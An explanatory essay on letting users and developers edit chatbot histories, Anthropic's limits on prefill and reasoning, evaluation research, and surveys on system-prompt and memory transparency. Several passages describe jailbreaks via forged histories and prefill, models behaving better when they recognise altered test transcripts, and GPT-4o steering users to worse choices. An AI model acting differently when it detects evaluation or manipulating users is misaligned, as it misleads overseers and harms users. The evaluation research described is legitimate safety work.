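The model is less likely, on average, to be right when it can read its own earlier replies, because they contain its early guesses about what the user wanted. Huang and colleagues' tests on maths problems support this. The model was less accurate when users revealed a problem in pieces, and removing its earlier replies recovered some of the lost accuracy.

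The inequality doesn't hold for every kind of conversation. In ordinary chats, removing all the model's replies slightly lowered the quality of its answers, because people often refer back to earlier replies. If a user writes "The second one is not working", the model can't tell what they mean without the list it gave them. Removing the whole history lowered quality much more. These results favour letting people remove a particular reply over clearing everything.

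### Interfaces for editing the context

Researchers began designing such controls soon after ChatGPT appeared. *Memory Sandbox* (Huang, Kamana and Gutierrez, 2023) let users hide, edit, delete and reorder the pieces of a conversation, or merge them into a summary. Pieces hidden from the model stayed visible to the user in grey. The prototype ran on GPT-3.5, and its designers had not yet tested it with users.

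Later designs use the same ideas. Participants in a workshop described in *Insights into User Interface Innovations from a Design Thinking Workshop at deRSE25* (2025) proposed a checkbox beside every message to include it in the context or leave it out. Others wanted to drag useful answers into a new chat. *Conversations in Space* (2026) argues for letting people reuse, compare and transform parts of a conversation instead of asking for a whole new response each time.

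Barry and Hines let the user describe the change in words. In their prototype, someone who asked about Ireland's economy in 2021 can switch to an editing mode and type that they meant Iceland. A model then rewrites the entire conversation, including its own replies, as though the user had asked about Iceland from the start.

Seventeen people, 15 of them researchers or software professionals, tried three tasks with this prototype and with an ordinary chat. They rated the editable version better on all five questions, including how easy it was to make corrections and how confident they were that the chatbot would follow them. Fifteen of the 17 said they would use such a feature. But the participants followed a script, and one question was whether the conversation was free of outdated information, which the prototype was designed to remove. The study didn't measure whether the model's later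 answers were more accurate.

Several participants disliked losing the original text, and some wanted to compare versions or go back to an earlier one. Barry and Hines also warn that the model may misunderstand a requested edit or apply it inconsistently. This risk is specific to editing by request. A checkbox that leaves out one reply can't change the wording of the others, and the user can tick it again to restore the reply.

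### How Anthropic narrowed developers' access

In 2025 Microsoft's *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think* reported that many AI systems that accept conversation history from the client could be misled by it, while systems that keep the history on their servers, such as ChatGPT and Copilot, were not exposed in the same way. Microsoft recommended that companies either store the history on their servers or sign it cryptographically so that they can detect changes. Neither measure is easy to enforce on someone who runs an open model on their own computer.

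Anthropic has since restricted two things that developers could do.

| Date in 2026 | Claude models | Restriction | API accounts affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Opus 4.6 | No prefill | All |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | Claude's reasoning works only with an unaltered history | Created on or after 31 August |
| 22 September to 7 October | Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | The same limit on reasoning | Created on or after 31 August |
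| 9 November | Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | The same limit on reasoning | All |

Anthropic used to recommend prefill, which means writing the start of Claude's reply for it. Its older guide, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, suggests starting with an opening bracket to make Claude go straight to structured data, or with a character's name to keep it in role. Claude models from 4.6 onwards don't accept prefills. The prefill example in Anthropic's current documentation uses Sonnet 4.5, which was due to leave the API on 30 November.

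The release notes give no reason for the change. Security is a plausible one, since attackers have used prefill for jailbreaks (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, 2026). In *Fixing the Claude 4.6 prefilling removal with one import change*, the developer ProAndMax complained that Anthropic had removed the feature without a transition period, and published a tool that turns each prefill into an instruction to begin the response with that text. Claude may not follow the instruction, whereas prefill put the text directly into the response. Developers who only want data in a fixed format have lost little, because Anthropic now offers structured outputs, which guarantee the format.

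Anthropic's support article *Preserved thinking* describes a limit on editing earlier turns. Claude writes out its reasoning before it answers. Anthropic encrypts this reasoning and returns it to the developer's software, which sends it back with the next message so that Claude can build on it. The API now checks that the system prompt, the tools and the messages before the reasoning are unchanged. If any of them has changed, the request fails, unless the developer has chosen to drop the affected reasoning, in which case Claude answers the edited conversation without it.

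Anthropic introduced the check to make it harder to copy its models. Competitors can train a model on Claude's output, which is called distillation, and Claude's reasoning is especially valuable for this. Anthropic says that people could alter the conversation history to expose the encrypted reasoning, and that copying campaigns often use thousands of fake accounts. It applied the check to new accounts first because it sees the most abuse there. People who use Claude's own apps don't have to change anything.

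The check therefore does little about the weakness Microsoft described. A developer can still send replies that Claude never wrote, as long as the request doesn't include reasoning from a different history. Anthropic's API guide still says that earlier turns don't have to come from Claude.

The effect on honest developers depends on the edit. Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* tells them to keep conversations "append-only", meaning they should add new instructions at the end and leave earlier text alone. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, lists practices that can now cause errors, including removing messages and replacing old ones with a summary. If a developer changes one tool description halfway through a programming agent's long task, the agent could lose useful reasoning, and Claude may have to do more work to make up for it.

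Losing the reasoning matters less when the edit removes a mistake. Anthropic's technical guide, also called *Preserved thinking*, advises developers who delete secrets or planted text from a conversation history to also remove all the reasoning that follows it, presumably because that reasoning may repeat what they deleted. Similarly, if Dana deleted the reply about a knee sprain but the assistant kept its hidden reasoning about it, she might get the same bad training plan.

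### What outside evaluators lose

Safety researchers alter a model's replies to put it in situations it would rarely reach by itself. They might give it a transcript in which it has already begun to sabotage a project and see whether it continues. If the model realises that someone else wrote the earlier replies, it may behave better than it would in real use and so look safer than it is.

Wang and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute and the research organisation Constellation, studied how often models detect such edits. They wrote 1,527 harmless questions about preferences, such as whether the model would choose independent or blockbuster games, and kept those that a model answered consistently. They made the model appear to favour the other option by altering its reasoning, writing the start of its answer or inventing an earlier reply. They then asked the model whether it had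 written the text itself.

Claude Opus 4.5 identified between 9 and 35 percent of these changes, depending on the method, and never denied writing text that was its own. Altered reasoning was the easiest change to detect, and an invented earlier reply was the hardest. In 28 percent of the cases with an invented reply, the model returned to its usual preference without identifying the reply as someone else's. An evaluator who relied on the model to report tampering would miss these cases, even though the tampering had not changed the answer.

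How often models detect edits depends heavily on how researchers ask. With the most explicit questions, Opus 4.5 caught 95 percent of changes to its reasoning. When researchers only asked models to continue a conversation containing a replaced reply, almost none mentioned the change. A model may notice an edit without mentioning it, so the lack of a mention doesn't show that a test is realistic.

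A model's denial that it wrote something is also weak evidence that it didn't. When shown transcripts of programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly all of them, including most of its own successful work. GPT-5.2 was more likely to claim a transcript as its own if the task had succeeded. In some tests, models detected hidden formatting tags that the researchers' software had accidentally added.

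Anthropic's restrictions make some of this research harder to repeat on its newest models. Wang and colleagues could run their main experiment only on models that accept prefill. They found 22, of which eight had enough stable preferences to be useful. Outsiders can't write the opening of Fable 5.2's next reply, or alter its history while keeping its original reasoning. They can still invent whole earlier replies, as Wang and colleagues did when they tested Opus 4.6. Opus 4.5 was also least likely to detect this kind of change, so evaluators still have one of the more useful methods.

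Researchers can continue to use prefill on open models. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) tells Meta's Llama 3.1 that there is a 50 percent chance someone else wrote the beginning of its response, then asks whether someone did. But results from an older open model are a poor substitute for testing the models that most people use. Anthropic could let approved evaluators use prefill on its models. It already limits Mythos 5.2 to organisations it has verified, and it lets researchers apply to use some retired models. Otherwise, the public would depend on Anthropic's own staff for tests that outsiders can't check.

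### When the platform rewrites the history

Platforms also change the conversation history themselves. Since November 2025, Claude's apps have summarised earlier messages when a chat approaches its length limit. In its release note, Anthropic describes this as a way to continue a conversation indefinitely and mentions no way for users to read or correct the summary. ChatGPT shortens long conversations too.

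An accurate summary can still leave out what the user needs. An example in LiteLLM's *Day 0 Support*, a guide for developers, reduces an exchange about building a web scraper to one sentence. The sentence includes the user's request and the tools in the assistant's answer, but leaves out any code. If the user had added that the program must wait ten seconds between requests, a summary like this could easily omit that condition, and the next version of the program might break the website's rules.

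Huang and colleagues found that replacing each of the model's replies with a single-sentence summary often produced better answers than keeping the replies in full. They kept every word the user had written, so the experiment supports summarising the model's replies but doesn't show whether summarising the user's messages too would make answers worse. Platforms that summarise conversations automatically could reduce that risk by keeping the user's messages word for word for longer than the model's, since users usually write much less.

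Anthropic treats its own summaries differently from those made by developers. Since September, developers have been able to ask the API to summarise a conversation. The API signs the summary, and Claude's reasoning from the recent messages can stay valid. A summary written by a developer's own software counts as altering the history. This makes sense as a measure against copying, because the signature proves where the summary came from, though not whether it is accurate. A developer who corrects an error in the history may lose the reasoning that Anthropic's uncorrected version would have kept.

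### Keeping an unalterable log

A platform could keep the text a model works from separate from the record of what happened. Users could delete, reorder or correct anything in a working copy, while a log kept the original messages and every edit, including who made it and when. Each reply in the log would point to the version of the context the model had read.

Parts of this design are already in use. *Use threads with the Cortex Agent REST API*, a guide from the data-storage company Snowflake, describes a system that stores summaries alongside the original messages. A developer can fetch the latest summary and the messages that came after it, and the earlier messages remain available. Anthropic likewise advises developers to keep some system messages in the stored history while leaving them out of requests to models that don't accept them. Its one-turn reminders also stay in the history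 after Claude stops reading them.

Any of these arrangements may allow changes to the record, since a company that can delete a stored message can usually change it. Storing history on a server also doesn't always produce a lasting record. Anthropic's message threads, which it began testing in November, keep an API conversation on the server so that developers can send smaller requests, but the server deletes a thread within an hour of its last use.

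A log would give the participants in Barry and Hines's study the earlier versions they missed, and would let a user undo a bad edit. It would also show an investigator whether a harmful answer followed an invented reply. But it wouldn't prevent the answer, because the model would still read the altered version. The platform could mark edited replies in the context as written by the user, which might make the model more careful about relying on them. The platform would have to test this, because models follow such labels inconsistently.

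The main objection to keeping a log of edits, as to an undo history for memory, is privacy, because people who delete a message may want it erased. A log that employers could also read would be even more intrusive. Anthropic already lets companies on its Enterprise plan retrieve transcripts of their employees' sessions, including some that ran on the employees' own machines, so a manager might still see the original of anything an employee edits.

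A platform could offer two commands, one to stop the model reading a message and another to erase it. After an erasure, the log could keep only the date and a digital fingerprint of the text. If Dana had saved a copy, she could prove that it matched the erased message, but the company would no longer hold her words. This would not be enough for a hospital or bank that must keep full records by law, and Barry and Hines accept that editable transcripts may be unsuitable for legal and audit work.

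### Edited chats as evidence

Suppose Dana complains that the assistant told her ibuprofen was safe to take with her tablets, and sends the company a copy of the chat. If users can edit replies, the company can say that she wrote the advice herself. She might also have deleted her own message saying that she had stopped taking the tablets, which would make the assistant's genuine reply misleading.

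This problem existed before editable apps. Anyone can alter a screenshot, and an API log on a developer's computer doesn't prove what the model said. A person can also mislead by showing the one branch in which the model gave a bad answer and leaving out the nine in which it didn't. Official editing tools would make it easier for users to alter conversations and for companies to dismiss genuine complaints as edited. The Grok incidents were hard to dismiss partly because the replies were public and many people had seen them.

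Asking the model doesn't establish whether it wrote a reply, since Opus 4.6 denied writing its own text and GPT-5.2 apologised for text it hadn't written. A watermark, a hidden pattern in the text that software can detect, helps a little more. Anthropic has added one to text from Fable 5.1 since September and from several older models since November. It could support Dana's claim that the advice came from Claude, but it can't show what she had told Claude beforehand.

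A signature covering each reply and the context behind it would be better evidence. Dana could export a signed copy, and anyone could check whether it had changed since the model answered. She could still edit her working copy, and only the edited version would lose its signature. The signature would also have to cover the blocks and summaries the platform added. Otherwise it would prove what Dana and the assistant said to each other, but not whether the platform had told the assistant to recommend a partner's painkiller.

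## What users say they want

When researchers ask people about the hidden text behind a chatbot's answers, most say they want to see it and have some influence over it. Few want to rewrite it freely, and some would rather not deal with it at all. Opinions about memory depend more on the situation, because a stored fact that saves effort in one conversation can be unwelcome in another.

### A survey about system prompts

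For *Who Controls the Conversation?*, Neumann and colleagues recruited 109 adults through Prolific and paid them to take a survey of about 40 minutes. All of them spoke fluent English and had used conversational AI. More than half lived in Britain or the United States, two thirds had a university degree, and 44 percent used AI at least daily. Only 12 percent did not know that system prompts existed, so they were probably better informed as a group than the average user.

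Participants read an explanation of system prompts with short extracts from those of Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4. Each person then looked more closely at three of seven topics, such as safety or communication style, with four or five real instructions for each. One instruction was to "resist the user's instructions but always listen to them". For the questions on transparency, participants saw mock-ups of a chat app that offered information about its prompt at eight moments, including first use, a change of model and a visit to the settings page.

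When asked whether they wanted to see system prompts, 68 percent of respondents said yes, 21 percent said it depended on the situation and 11 percent said no. Those who said it depended often mentioned legal, medical or financial advice. Others wanted to look only when something had gone wrong, such as when the model refused an innocent request.

Most participants also saw risks in disclosure, with 73 percent agreeing that attackers could exploit a prompt's wording and 57 percent agreeing that detailed prompts could help people misuse the system. Since 89 percent wanted at least some transparency, at least 67 of the 109 participants must have wanted it while accepting the argument about attackers. But the survey asked only whether the argument was valid, so these participants may have thought the risk was trivial, or thought it was serious and still wanted to read the prompt.

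The full prompt was the most popular kind of disclosure, with 27 percent of choices, followed by a summary of it, with 23 percent. These are shares of 333 choices, although Neumann and colleagues describe them in one place as shares of participants. Participants picked the moments when they would want information, then chose what to see at each one, so a person who wanted the full prompt at three moments counted three times. The figures therefore don't show how many people want the full prompt, but 25 participants, or 23 percent, chose it for the settings page, so at least that many do. In settings, the full prompt was more popular than a summary, with 47 percent of choices against 15 percent. At the start of a new chat, a summary was more popular, with 39 percent against 18 percent for the full prompt.

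The survey also asked what influence people wanted over the prompt.

| Preferred influence | People, of 109 |
|---|---|
| Set preferences without editing the text | 22 |
| Choose between preset options | 16 |
| Let the prompt adapt automatically | 15 |
| Edit it without restriction | 9 |
| Influence it in specific situations | 8 |
| Unsure | 8 |
| Depends on use | 6 |
| Apply personal or organisational standards | 2 |
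| No influence, but want to know how it is designed | 9 |
| No influence | 14 |

Neumann and colleagues report that 79 percent wanted some control, but this figure counts everyone except the last two groups. It includes people who were unsure, said it depended, or wanted the prompt to adapt by itself, which leaves more to the system and less to the user. The other 57 people counted, or 52 percent, chose a more direct kind of influence.

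Only 8 percent wanted unrestricted editing. One participant did not want "to act as a developer for the AI" and doubted they could predict how edits would affect its answers. Another expected some people to use full control to get information about weapons or suicide.

### What the answers imply for design

Overall, participants favoured a short summary when someone starts using a product, the full text available in the settings, and a limited set of choices about how the model behaves. Neumann and colleagues propose something similar, with direct editing only for advanced users who opt in after a warning. A platform could offer all this and keep its safety rules fixed, since few participants asked to be able to change everything.

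The survey is less useful for deciding how much safety wording to publish. When participants chose particular topics to read about, compliance and safety came first, with about a fifth of the choices. People were most curious about the rules that companies have the best reason to withhold. They were also more comfortable with safety instructions than with any other kind, so distrust alone doesn't explain their curiosity. Only about 11 percent of choices were for an explanation instead of the full text. The survey had no question about whether people would accept an explanation if publishing the exact wording of a safety rule helped attackers.

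Tools and other operational details came last, with under 8 percent of the choices. That low share is a poor reason to leave tool descriptions unpublished, since they can affect whether the model promotes the company's other products.

Many of the people who wanted to set preferences might be content with ChatGPT's existing custom instructions. But those rank below the system prompt, and Neumann and colleagues warn that users may overestimate their influence. If Dana asks for blunt answers while a hidden system prompt tells the model to be encouraging, her setting may have very little effect.

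### What a small survey of wishes can't show

The 89 percent figure for wanting some transparency would have a margin of error of about six percentage points even if the 109 participants had been a random sample. They were paid volunteers, so the real uncertainty is larger. But 89 percent is high enough that moderate sampling bias probably wouldn't have turned a minority into a majority. The figure for unrestricted editing is based on nine people.

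The participants also didn't have to accept a slower app, a higher price or more jailbreaks in exchange for transparency. On average they ticked 5.1 reasons for seeing system prompts and 1.6 against, but the reasons in favor were more attractive to choose. They included knowing what the AI can reliably do, while one reason against was that prompts "might highlight inconsistencies I'd rather not think about", which few people would care to admit.

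Users' stated preferences can change sharply depending on the terms they are offered. In a 2026 survey by the American Foundation for the Blind, 60 percent of respondents said they would prefer an AI reader to a human for sensitive documents if the tool neither saved nor shared the images. Among disabled respondents, 17 percent said they would prefer the AI reader if a technology company received the images.

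The survey also doesn't show what people would do. Neumann and colleagues acknowledge that they measured stated preferences, and they cite research finding that most people never change a system's default settings. Many who asked for the full prompt in settings might never open it, though they could still reasonably want it there in case they get a strange answer. But a platform can't rely on users to notice a bad instruction just because most of them said they wanted to see the prompt.

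### Disabled users and facts that turn up in the wrong place

Interviews give a better idea of why people want a control, but not of how many want it. For *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), Taheri, Carrington and colleagues interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States about what they tell AI assistants. Seven welcomed an assistant that remembered their disability or other facts about their bodies. One said, "I don't want to keep reminding ChatGPT that I can't see." Repeating the same facts in every chat takes more effort for someone who types slowly, so switching memory off to protect privacy burdens them more than most users.

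The same memories turned up where people didn't want them. One participant had told an assistant that caregivers prepare things for them in the morning. Now, whenever it suggests a glass of water before bed, it adds that the caregivers should loosen the cap on the bottle, even when no caregiver is there. The participant has given up correcting it and scrolls past. Another participant, who does research for clients, found that the assistant had recorded organisations they had never worked for as their employers.

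Deleting the entry would fix the second problem but not the first, because the fact about the caregivers is true and sometimes useful. That participant has no way to limit where the fact applies. They already keep separate accounts for business and personal life, because they find it easier to explain something twice than to separate two subjects that an assistant has mixed. Anthropic's decision to give Claude's chat app and Cowork a single memory makes things worse for such a user.

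Some participants did not want more controls. The interviewer suggested a switch on each message to set whether the assistant should remember it, and four of the eight people who discussed the idea rejected it. One pointed out that nobody can say in advance when a fact will be relevant. Another would never use the switch because they wouldn't notice whether the assistant had saved something. A third participant thought controls over what passes between sessions would "probably be overwhelming", and said, "Sometimes I don't mind, the less I know, the better."

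The participant who preferred to know less also wanted a way to make the assistant forget personal health symptoms. Users may not want to manage memory every day but still want a way to fix it when it goes wrong. All five people who discussed a visible record of what the assistant stores and where its facts come from liked the idea. But the interviewer had raised that idea too, and people easily approve of a feature in conversation.

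Some users worry about who else can see what they tell an assistant. Six participants found it easier to tell an assistant about their disability than to tell people, because it didn't judge them. Three thought mainly about the company storing the information, and told the assistant less. A memory page can show them what the assistant has stored, but not which employees can read that information. Another participant wanted the assistant to remember everything, provided nobody else could get into the account.

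These were experienced users, several of whom worked in technology. Even so, one learned during the interview that assistants keep memories at all.

### Companions that remember at the wrong moment

In *Before Bringing It Up*, Guo, He and Quan (2026) interviewed 14 users of AI companions and virtual characters, eight of them about memory. One woman was happily singing karaoke when her companion asked whether she was okay, because she had felt low two days before. The memory was accurate, so she would have had no reason to correct it.

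One participant wanted the companion to ask before using a memory. The woman at karaoke wanted an editable store where she could mark entries as wrong or out of date, and two others talked about inspecting, changing or deleting what the companion kept. Guo and colleagues treat these as answers to different problems, since editing lets users control what the system keeps, while being asked lets them control a particular use of it. But asking can itself do harm, because a companion that asks whether it may mention a painful breakup has already brought it up. Guo and colleagues suggest a question that doesn't reveal the memory and is easy to decline. None of the participants objected to being asked, but a companion that asked every time would be tiresome.

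Old information caused much of users' annoyance. One AI companion still acted as if its user had a cold from weeks earlier. Another user thought a passing mood should be remembered for a week at most. Such entries could expire automatically, so users wouldn't have to delete them. Broad conclusions about personality are harder to handle this way because they have no obvious expiry date. One person resented being treated as introverted in every situation. Explicit corrections could help in such cases.

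The model could also do some of the work. Guo and colleagues wrote instructions that make it check, before using a memory, whether the memory is still true, permitted, useful, timely and no broader than the evidence. Across 400 pairs of replies from five models, two AI judges preferred the replies written with these checks by net margins of 15 and 23 percentage points. On two of the models, the researchers also compared the full instructions with a version that had the same general conversational advice but no rules about memory, and the margins were only 5.6 and 7.5 points. No users judged the replies, so it is too early to say that people would find such a companion less intrusive.

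### The profiles that Bing hid

Mikhail Parakhin, who worked on Microsoft's Bing, said the team first planned to let people see and edit their profiles, which included the system's inferences about them (quoted in Willison, 2025). He found users "ridiculously sensitive". When told they had narcissistic tendencies, they denied it, and the team "had to hide" the profiles.

This is one person's brief recollection, without numbers, and people who took offence would have been easier to notice than people who read their profiles and didn't mind. It is still useful because the person was running a commercial product and had wanted to show the profiles.

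The team's stated difficulty was that users disagreed with their profiles. This is weak evidence for hiding profiles, because an editable profile exists so that users can disagree with it. Hiding the profile removes the complaint, but the system may still use it to shape answers. In Europe, a person could still request the profile under the GDPR, and would probably be angrier to discover it that way.

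Better wording would help in some cases. "Often asks for help with arguments at work" describes what someone has done, and the person can check it. "Has narcissistic tendencies" is close to a diagnosis, which a search engine should not make from chats. But the model has to read the gentler sentence too. If the platform showed that sentence to the user and gave the model the label, the memory page would be deceptive.

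The account seems to be a reason not to make this kind of inference at all. The label seems unlikely to help Bing answer a question, and it could easily make the answers condescending. A company that would be embarrassed to show a user an entry should consider whether it needs the entry. One of the disabled participants in the interviews had a similar concern, and used ChatGPT without an account so that it couldn't build up a picture and give "an evaluation of who I am".

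Exceptions include safety notes about suicide, where the system may need to record something the user would dispute. Some people would also prefer never to read a profile of themselves, even a kindly written one. A platform can respect that by showing the profile only when they open it.

### Whether seeing the context earns deserved trust

Xu and colleagues cite a study in which a chatbot's memory lowered users' assessments of it when they couldn't see that memory and raised them when they could. This gives companies a commercial reason to show users what a chatbot remembers, but it doesn't establish that the chatbot deserved the higher assessments.

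Xu and colleagues built standing memory rules, and the 15 people who tried them trusted them more than ordinary controls. But participants gave their ratings after one prepared task with each version. A label told them when a conversation had been "kept out of the AI's memory", but the study didn't test a false label, so it can't show whether people would have noticed one.

A longer trial suggests that they might not. In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026), 19 adults used an AI companion for 14 days. The system estimated the user's emotions in each of 1,093 sessions, and the researchers compared its estimates with the user's own ratings. How well people felt the system understood them was almost unrelated to the accuracy of its estimates. The correlations with the size of the error ranged from −0.014 to 0.101, where 0 means no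 relation.

Participants never saw the estimates, and 96 percent of their ratings were 5 or higher out of 7, which left little variation to explain. Feeling understood also differs from trusting a memory page. But the result fits the experiment cited by Jiang and colleagues, in which people rated GPT-4o as helpful even while it steered them towards worse choices. Users' confidence is therefore poor evidence that a hidden context is harmless, and may be poor evidence about a visible one.

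The survey of system prompts asked people what they wanted to see, but not whether reading a prompt changed their trust. Researchers could show one group an accurate summary of a prompt and another group a summary that left out an important instruction. If both groups trusted the product equally, the summaries would be reassuring people without informing them.

### How often people use the controls

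There is even less evidence on actual use, and none of these studies counted how often ordinary users open a memory page. Among the 12 disabled participants, one regularly asked assistants what information they had and corrected the roughly 10% that was wrong. Another inspected memory through developer tools and complained that the normal settings were "quite buried". The participant who preferred to know less had never checked.

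Quan and colleagues found that users typed a correction in 4 percent of sessions. Every correction followed a rating of 4 or lower for how well the companion had understood, and only about 4 percent of ratings were that low, so users seem to have corrected the system nearly every time they gave it a rating that low. But nine of the 19 users said that their corrections hadn't lasted or that they had eventually stopped making them, while six saw their feedback take effect.

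Xu and colleagues found similar discouragement when they surveyed 146 people who had wanted an AI to forget something. Some had done nothing because they didn't know what would work. Others had deleted the information repeatedly and still doubted that it was gone, which the tests of memory software largely justify. The survey included only people who had had this experience, so it can't show how common the experience is.

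If few people open a company's memory page, that could mean that users don't care about it, are satisfied, have never heard of it, can't find it or have given up on it. To tell these apart, the company would need to publish how many people open the page, how many change something there, and how often an error returns after a user corrects it.
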